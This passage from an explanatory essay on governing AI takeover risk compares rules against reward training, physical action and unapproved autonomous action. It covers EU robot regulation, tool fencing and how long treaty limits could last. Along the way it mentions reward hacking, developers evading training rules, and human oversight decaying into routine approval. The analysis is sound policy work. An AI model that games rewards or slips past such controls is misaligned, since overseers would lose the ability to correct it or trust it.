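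The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers many kinds of robot, already contains a limit on action space. A machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule suits a welding arm much better than a humanoid whose owner expects it to do any household task.

Perlo and colleagues found large gaps in the regulation of such general-purpose robots. There is no established process for certifying that they are safe in homes and schools, and certifiers would have few tests to use. Rules on monitoring after sale are vague and sometimes conflict. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep records of safety decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months. The law barely addresses the concentration of power. Governments have also not settled whether a robot should be allowed to build other robots, which matters more to the takeover argument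 than most of the rules on collisions.

### Cars, factories, medicine and weapons

A taboo works best when everyone can recognise a violation. The Future of Life Institute cites human cloning and biological weapons as profitable or powerful technologies that countries have banned. Neither was already part of daily life or had an established industry with tens of billions of dollars a year behind it.

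A strict taboo on physical action by AI would rule out self-driving cars, which Tegmark expects to prevent many road deaths. It would also rule out a pump that adjusts a diabetic's insulin during sleep, when waiting for the patient's approval could be more dangerous. In factories, it would have to distinguish an arm that follows a fixed program from one that learned its movements, though both can crush a hand. Exempting all of these would leave a taboo mainly on general-purpose robots. That is closer to the real concern, but such robots are much harder to recognise from outside, because a software update can make a narrow machine more general.

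Weapons are the hardest case. Tegmark counts military AI as a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of it. Gwern describes the opposite pressure in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots was turning human oversight into routine approval. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards. Any country that observed the taboo would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

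Physical automation can still meet effective resistance. Perlo and colleagues cite American dockworkers, whose union recently won a dispute over automation in ports. The dockworkers were protecting their jobs, and they could stop work at the ports. Researchers who disapprove of robots have no comparable power over the companies that build them.

### What each rule would catch

Razied's proposal combines a rule about training with a rule about action space, while most newer proposals focus on autonomy. The table applies a strict version of each of these three criteria to familiar systems.

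| System | No reward training | No physical action | No action without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor answering questions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 answering questions | Caught | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-3 connected to a command line | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Caught |
| Coding agent trained by RL | Caught | Mostly allowed | Caught |
| Robot trained only by imitation | Allowed | Caught | Caught |
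| Robot trained by RL | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Text predictor helping a person plan an attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All three catch the robot in Razied's warning. They differ mainly over the systems that exist in large numbers now.

A rule on training methods addresses the cause of reward hacking, but developers could get around it by generating many answers and keeping the best, or by having robots imitate their own successes. The rule would also forbid the RLHF that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, unless it made an exception. Inspectors could not easily tell from a finished model how its developer had trained it. Keep the Future Human describes a possible remedy, in which chips produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing used in a training run.

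A rule on action space is easier to check, because people can see whether a system has a motor. Engineers can also enforce it outside the model. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls one method "tool fencing", in which the tool rejects any forbidden command the model sends. For example, a valve controller could reject commands to open the valve beyond a set point. But a rule confined to physical actions would have allowed the attack on Hugging Face.

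A regulator that tested only the model would also miss what *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls "embodiment gain", the abilities a model gains when someone gives it sensors and actuators.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defends a broader version of this rule, which would restrict what AI systems control and know without limiting their intelligence. It argues that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone uses it to build something. It concedes that a system could gain control by manipulating people, and that limiting intelligence delays progress in every scenario it models. Its models leave out races between competitors, the main reason to doubt that companies would keep to such limits.

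A rule on autonomy covers both coding agents and robots, however they were trained. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports treating autonomy separately from capability, because designers can choose how much autonomy to give a system of any capability. It proposes five levels of autonomy and a certificate stating an agent's level. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency and setting a legal limit on it, as governments do for vehicle emissions. *Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions an agent carries out by itself rather than on the computing used to train it.

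Such rules can fail if people approve actions without checking them, and Amdahl's law gives companies a growing reason to allow this. For robots, regulators would have to let people approve whole tasks rather than each action. None of the three rules prevents misuse of a text predictor. Preventing that would require separate controls on who can use a model and what it will answer.

### How long a restriction could last

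Even a well-designed rule might become harder to enforce over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if chips spread to more places, better algorithms reduce the computing needed, or someone releases a dangerous model that nobody can recall. It recommends acting early, because people may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. Plan A projects that even a treaty with inspections would hold for only a decade or two. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also projects that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a cheating country could use in secret.

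Better algorithms are a particular problem for a rule on training because they spread as text and code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore restrict some AI research as well as computing power, though it calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". This is much more coercive than asking researchers to change topic, but it follows from the same concern that a few researchers can undo the restraint of all the others by publishing a method.

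Robots spread more slowly than algorithms, so a limit on general-purpose robots might remain enforceable for longer than a limit on RL. But the limit would have to begin before robot manufacturers and their customers were numerous enough to defeat it, and investment in robotics has more than quadrupled since Razied proposed the taboo.
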